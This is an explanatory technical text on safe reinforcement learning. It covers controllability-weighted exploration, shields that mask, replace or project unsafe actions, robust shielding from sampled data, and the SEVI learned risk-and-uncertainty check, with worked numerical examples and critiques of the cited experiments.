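An action's controllability is C(s, a) = −E|δ|, where δ is the temporal-difference error, so controllability is low when the errors are large. The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ωC(s, a), where a larger ω means more caution. Because C is not part of Q, the agent still learns the ordinary return, and designers can lower ω later without restarting training.

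Suppose a move beside the drop earns −1 in 95% of cases and −100, for a fall, in the rest. If we ignore later rewards, the move's average reward is −5.95 and the average size of the error is 9.4. With ω = 0.5, its score drops to about −10.7. A deliberate step over the edge always earns −100, so once the robot has learned this, the error is zero, the step counts as perfectly controllable, and only its low return deters the robot. As with Geibel and Wysotzki's method, the agent has to learn the risk values before it can use them. García and Fernández consider this the main drawback of risk-directed exploration.

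Large prediction errors can come from a noisy environment or from the agent's poor estimates, so controllability reflects both. Early in training, the agent prefers actions whose results it has already learned to predict. Later, the remaining errors come mostly from randomness in the environment.

Gehring and Precup tested the method on a grid with slippery patches. Leaving a slippery square gave a random reward between −12 and 10. The average was −1, the same as on any other square, so an agent that considers only averages has no reason to avoid these patches. The agent that used controllability learned faster, and its returns varied less. It also stayed in the air longer in a helicopter task with random wind. With the most cautious setting, ω = 50, the agent improved quickly at first but ended with a worse policy because it explored too little.

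*Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) uses the same signal in the opposite way. Its exploring agent seeks large errors because they may indicate something it has not yet learned. This makes most sense in deterministic environments. If a robot sometimes skids beside a drop, its errors there would stay large, giving it a reason to keep going back.

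García and Fernández also describe Law's 2005 method, which gives each action a risk U and a score of p(1 − U) + (1 − p)Q, then chooses at random, favoring actions with higher scores. If two actions have the same Q, their risks are 0.2 and 0.8, and p is 0.5, their scores differ by 0.3. With odds proportional to e^(score ÷ 0.1), the agent picks the riskier action about once in 21 choices. That rate is acceptable if the danger is a scraped wheel, but not if it is a fall down the stairs.

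### How a shield works

A shield sits between the agent and the environment:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The shield uses a model to calculate every state the action could lead to.
3. It accepts the action if all these states are safe and each of them still offers at least one acceptable action.
4. Otherwise it corrects the action, and the environment receives the corrected version.

Step 3 requires that an acceptable action remain available. This keeps the agent out of positions like the turbine's at high fuel, which a shield that checked only one step ahead would allow.

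*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shields by how they correct the agent. Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be random or come from a fail-safe controller. Projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed.

Suppose a robot has two squares of floor between it and the drop, and can move up to three squares towards it at a time. A move of three ends in a fall. The robot's untrained policy has the probabilities in the first row, and each shield changes them as follows:

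| | Stay | One square | Two squares | Three squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Masking | 17% | 33% | 50% | 0 |
| Replacement with a random safe move | 23% | 33% | 43% | 0 |
| Replacement with staying put | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0 |
| Projection | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0 |

Masking keeps the probabilities of the safe moves in the same proportion to one another. Random replacement spreads the blocked 40% evenly across the safe moves, so the robot is more likely to try each of them. Projection adds the whole 40% to the move that ends right beside the drop.

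All four shields prevent every fall if the model is right. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot slides one square too far on a fifth of its moves. The shields still allow a move of two squares, which now sometimes ends in a fall. The risk per decision is 14% with projection, 10% with masking, 9% with random replacement and 6% with staying put. Projection does worst because it relies most heavily on the exact position of the boundary. Krasowski and colleagues found a related problem in their experiments. After several corrections in a row, their system had few safe actions left, and small numerical errors could leave the projection without a solution.

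### A comparison of the three corrections

Krasowski and colleagues compared the corrections on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and hovering a quadrotor that can move only in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each combination.

On the quadrotor, three of the five algorithms had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 after training without a shield. With a shield, the rate was zero in every case. The shields also improved performance, since hovering at the target is safe. For example, the average reward of SAC rose from −0.88 to −0.15 with random replacement and to −0.20 with projection, where zero is the best possible. Projection corrected 52% of the actions, and random replacement only 5%.

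Replacement gave the highest average reward across the five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it for that reason and because it is easy to build. But with TD3, another standard method, masking did best. Masking is simple when there are few actions, but the version for continuous actions requires the safe actions to form a box centred within the full range.

The simulated gusts came from the same range that the shield assumed, so there would be no violations as long as the software worked. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of how shields affect learning, but it did not test whether a designer could specify a correct range for a real drone.

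The guarantee applies only if the designer has such a range. The model can be much simpler than reality, but it must include everything the real system can do, so it has to allow for both randomness and incomplete knowledge. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe methods cannot be used where no such model exists. The shield also needs sensor readings that are correct within known limits. Even then, designers often settle for "legal safety", which does not count accidents that other people or vehicles make unavoidable.

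### A shield for uncertain probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) starts from data instead of a known model. It allows an episode to break a given rule with probability at most p. The rule can be "never touch a bomb", or a longer one, such as "after touching a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another step".

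Their method samples the result of every action in every state and puts a confidence interval around each transition probability, as in the robust criteria. It then calculates the lowest risk that the agent can still guarantee from each state:

b(s) = min over a: max over P in 𝒫(s, a): Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s′)

with b = 1 wherever the rule is already broken. The agent also carries a budget y for the risk it may still take, which starts at p. Before each step, it chooses the probabilities of its actions and a new budget v(s′) for each state that might follow. The shield accepts this choice if no new budget is below b(s′) and the average new budget is at most y under the worst probabilities in the set.

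Suppose a robot may fall on at most 10% of its trips, and has to cross two stretches beside the drop. In earlier trials it crossed the first stretch 91 times and the second 45 times without a fall. The upper ends of the 95% intervals for the risk of falling are about 4% and 8%. A fall uses up a budget of 1, so the budget v for the second stretch must satisfy

0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × v ≤ 0.10

which gives v = 0.0625. The robot may therefore use the second stretch on 78% of trips (0.0625 ÷ 0.08), and must take a safe detour on the others. A shield that used the observed frequencies would calculate a risk of zero and allow both stretches every time. The full method uses wider intervals than this, so that all of them together hold with the chosen confidence.

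Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield accepts keeps the risk within p, both during and after training. They also prove that, under a further condition on how the simplified states relate to the real ones, the best return the agent can achieve with the shield approaches that of the best safe policy as the number of samples grows.

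The proofs require a finite set of states that matter for safety, although the full environment can have more states. In a version of Pacman, for instance, the shield needs the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which give 4,624 states, but does not need to track which coins are left.

The method also requires knowing which transitions are possible, or the smallest probability a possible transition can have. Suppose the designers assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least 5%. After 72 crossings without a fall, the interval for the probability of a safe crossing starts above 95%, so the shield treats a fall as impossible. But if the true risk is 1% per crossing, the robot has about a 49% chance of completing all 72 without a fall. The assumption is therefore most dangerous for rare accidents, which designers are also most likely to overlook.

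The experiments compared robust shields, built from intervals, with shields built from observed frequencies, on two versions each of Pacman, a grid with bombs and a media-streaming task. With few or moderately many samples, agents using the frequency-based shields often broke the safety limit, although they earned good rewards. Agents using the robust shields kept to the limit but earned lower rewards until more data was available. With too few samples, the method sometimes could not build a robust shield because no policy was safe under every model in the set.

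The definition of "safe" was rather loose in some of these tests. In the version of Pacman with slippery moves, an agent could count as safe even if the ghost caught Pacman in up to half of all episodes. Each evaluation also used only 15 episodes, so a single failure lowered the measured safety to 93%. The proofs are stronger evidence for the guarantee than the experiments.

The guarantee also does not cover data collection. The bomb grid has 225 squares and five actions, so taking 20,000 samples for each combination of square and action requires 22.5 million samples, including many moves right next to a bomb. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took these samples in a simulator. A designer without an accurate simulator would have to collect the dangerous samples in the real environment.

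### A learned check that knows when it is unsure

When a robot arm uses cameras to push a plug into a socket, nobody can list all its states or every way the plug might jam. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore trains a network to predict danger. This lets it work directly with images, but without a formal guarantee.

For each proposed action, the network predicts the discounted probability of a future violation. Its training target is

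y = c + (1 − c) × γ × (predicted risk of the next action)

where c is 1 if the step is a violation and 0 otherwise. A violation thus gives a target of 1, and the steps that led to it inherit part of that risk.

The network outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β, which give both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m))

uncertainty = β ÷ (ν(α − 1))

Rajakrishnan and colleagues use the same uncertainty formula to choose experiences for replay, and ν again acts as a count of the evidence. If either value reaches its threshold, a recovery policy takes over and steers the arm towards a safer position. The learning policy regains control once both values for its proposed actions are below their thresholds.

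For the plug task, the thresholds are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. Suppose the network outputs m = −1, α = 3 and β = 4. The predicted risk is 0.27, which is below its threshold. If ν = 10, the uncertainty is 0.2 and the arm carries out the action. If ν = 2, the uncertainty is 1.0, so the recovery policy takes over even though the predicted risk is the same.

Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated tasks, pulling the middle block out of a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg, and on a real arm inserting a USB plug. The table shows the average number of unsafe events during a training run, with the final success rate in brackets:

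| Method | Blocks | Nut | USB plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 270 (67%) | 450 (52%) | 56 (71%) |
| Recovery triggered by an ordinary risk estimate | 220 (75%) | 358 (61%) | 35 (68%) |
| SEVI, triggered by risk only | 234 (77%) | 360 (63%) | 32 (66%) |
| SEVI, triggered by risk or uncertainty | 154 (81%) | 310 (67%) | 15 (83%) |

SEVI's new network did no better than an ordinary risk estimate until the agent could also act on the network's uncertainty. The results for the real arm come from three three-hour sessions. Unsafe events, such as jammed or misplaced plugs, fell from about one every three minutes to one every twelve, which is a large improvement but still frequent.

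The method also needs prior experience of failure. Shithil and Liu trained the risk network on recorded failures, used 50 further failures and 50 successes to set the thresholds, and had people guide the arm out of trouble 200 times to train the recovery policy. The method suits a factory that can tolerate some broken plugs. If an accident must never happen, the recordings would have to come from a simulator.

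### Correcting the environment or the policy

A shield also changes what the agent learns, because the action the agent proposed may not be the one that produced the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) compares two ways to handle this for shields that use projection. Designers can treat the shield as part of the environment, so that the agent can propose any action and learns from the result. Or they can treat it as the last layer of the policy, so that the learning algorithm calculates how each change in the proposed action would change the corrected one.

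In theory, the choice does not affect the best achievable return. For some algorithms that choose actions at random and estimate only the value of states, even the individual updates are identical. The choice makes a difference for policies that give one fixed action in each state.

Suppose a robot sets its speed towards a drop, a shield caps this speed at 0.1 metres per second, and the best speed is 0.05. If the policy commands either 0.2 or 0.3, the robot moves at 0.1 and gets the same return. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

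If the shield is part of the environment, the agent's estimate of the return becomes flat above 0.1, so it has no reason to lower its command. If the shield is part of the policy, the update is a product of three slopes:

(return per corrected speed) × (corrected speed per command) × (command per policy parameter)

The middle slope is zero above 0.1, so the whole update is zero. In both cases the robot keeps moving at 0.1, although 0.05 would be better. With several dimensions, only the part of the update perpendicular to the safety boundary is lost.

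The flat estimate comes from data and is never perfect, so a small error may by chance push the policy back into the safe range. The zero slope is exact, so it has no error that could do this. Consistent with this, Markgraf and colleagues found in their experiments that aliasing did more harm when the shield was part of the policy.

A common remedy is a penalty of w × (command − corrected action)². If a command of 0.3 is corrected to 0.1, the penalty is 0.04w. The penalty falls to zero at 0.1, so it pushes the command down to that boundary, and the ordinary return can then guide it to 0.05. When designers subtract the penalty from the reward, the agent also learns to avoid situations that would later require many corrections. For shields inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate estimate of future penalties, which has a similar effect. With suitable remedies, placing the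 shield inside the policy matched or outperformed the other arrangement across a range of tasks.

In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, PPO, a widely used algorithm, was trained on the quadrotor with discrete actions and projection, and a penalty reduced the share of corrected actions from 46% to 2%. With continuous actions and random replacement, PPO needed corrections on 23% of steps when it learned from its own proposed actions, but on 86% when it learned from the replacements, because PPO is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy. A policy that still needs frequent corrections after training is safe only if the shield keeps running.

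### False alarms and missed dangers

A check that blocks too many actions can prevent the agent from learning. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car whose shield is so cautious that the car stays at the side of the road forever. Alarms based on uncertainty may also never stop, because a blocked action yields no data to reduce the uncertainty. The robust robot that does nothing after ten attempts is an example. A recovery policy that always returns the agent to familiar states may not provide such data either.

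The rarer unsafe actions are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. In familiar conditions, SEVI's network recognised 82% of the unsafe attempts at inserting a plug and wrongly flagged 14% of the safe ones. If 50 of 1,000 attempts were unsafe, it would flag 41 of them along with 133 safe ones, so about three in four alarms would be false.

When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, the network raised fewer alarms, although unfamiliar conditions should cause more. It flagged only 57% of the unsafe attempts, along with 9% of the safe ones. In the nut task, changed conditions lowered the share of unsafe attempts it flagged from 66% to 48%. The network still balanced missed dangers and false alarms better overall than the alternatives, including ensembles, but it missed many dangers in the conditions that the uncertainty estimate was meant for.

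The reported benefit of the uncertainty trigger is also hard to interpret. When conditions in the plug task changed, the version that used risk alone wrongly flagged 36% of safe attempts, compared with 9% for the full version. Adding a second trigger to an otherwise identical check cannot reduce the number of alarms, so the two versions must have differed in something else, such as their risk thresholds.

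A threshold is not the same as an acceptable level of risk. SEVI's risk threshold for the plug task would let an action with a predicted risk of 0.6 go ahead. If the predictions were accurate and an interruption prevented the accident, it would be worth interrupting whenever

risk × harm of an accident > loss from an interruption

If a broken socket is as bad as 50 interrupted attempts, the threshold should be 2%. A threshold of 65% makes sense only if an interruption is almost two-thirds as bad as an accident, or if the network's numbers are not probabilities. Shithil and Liu report that changing both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9%. This suggests task performance is not very sensitive to the exact settings, but it doesn't show how many more accidents a higher threshold would allow.
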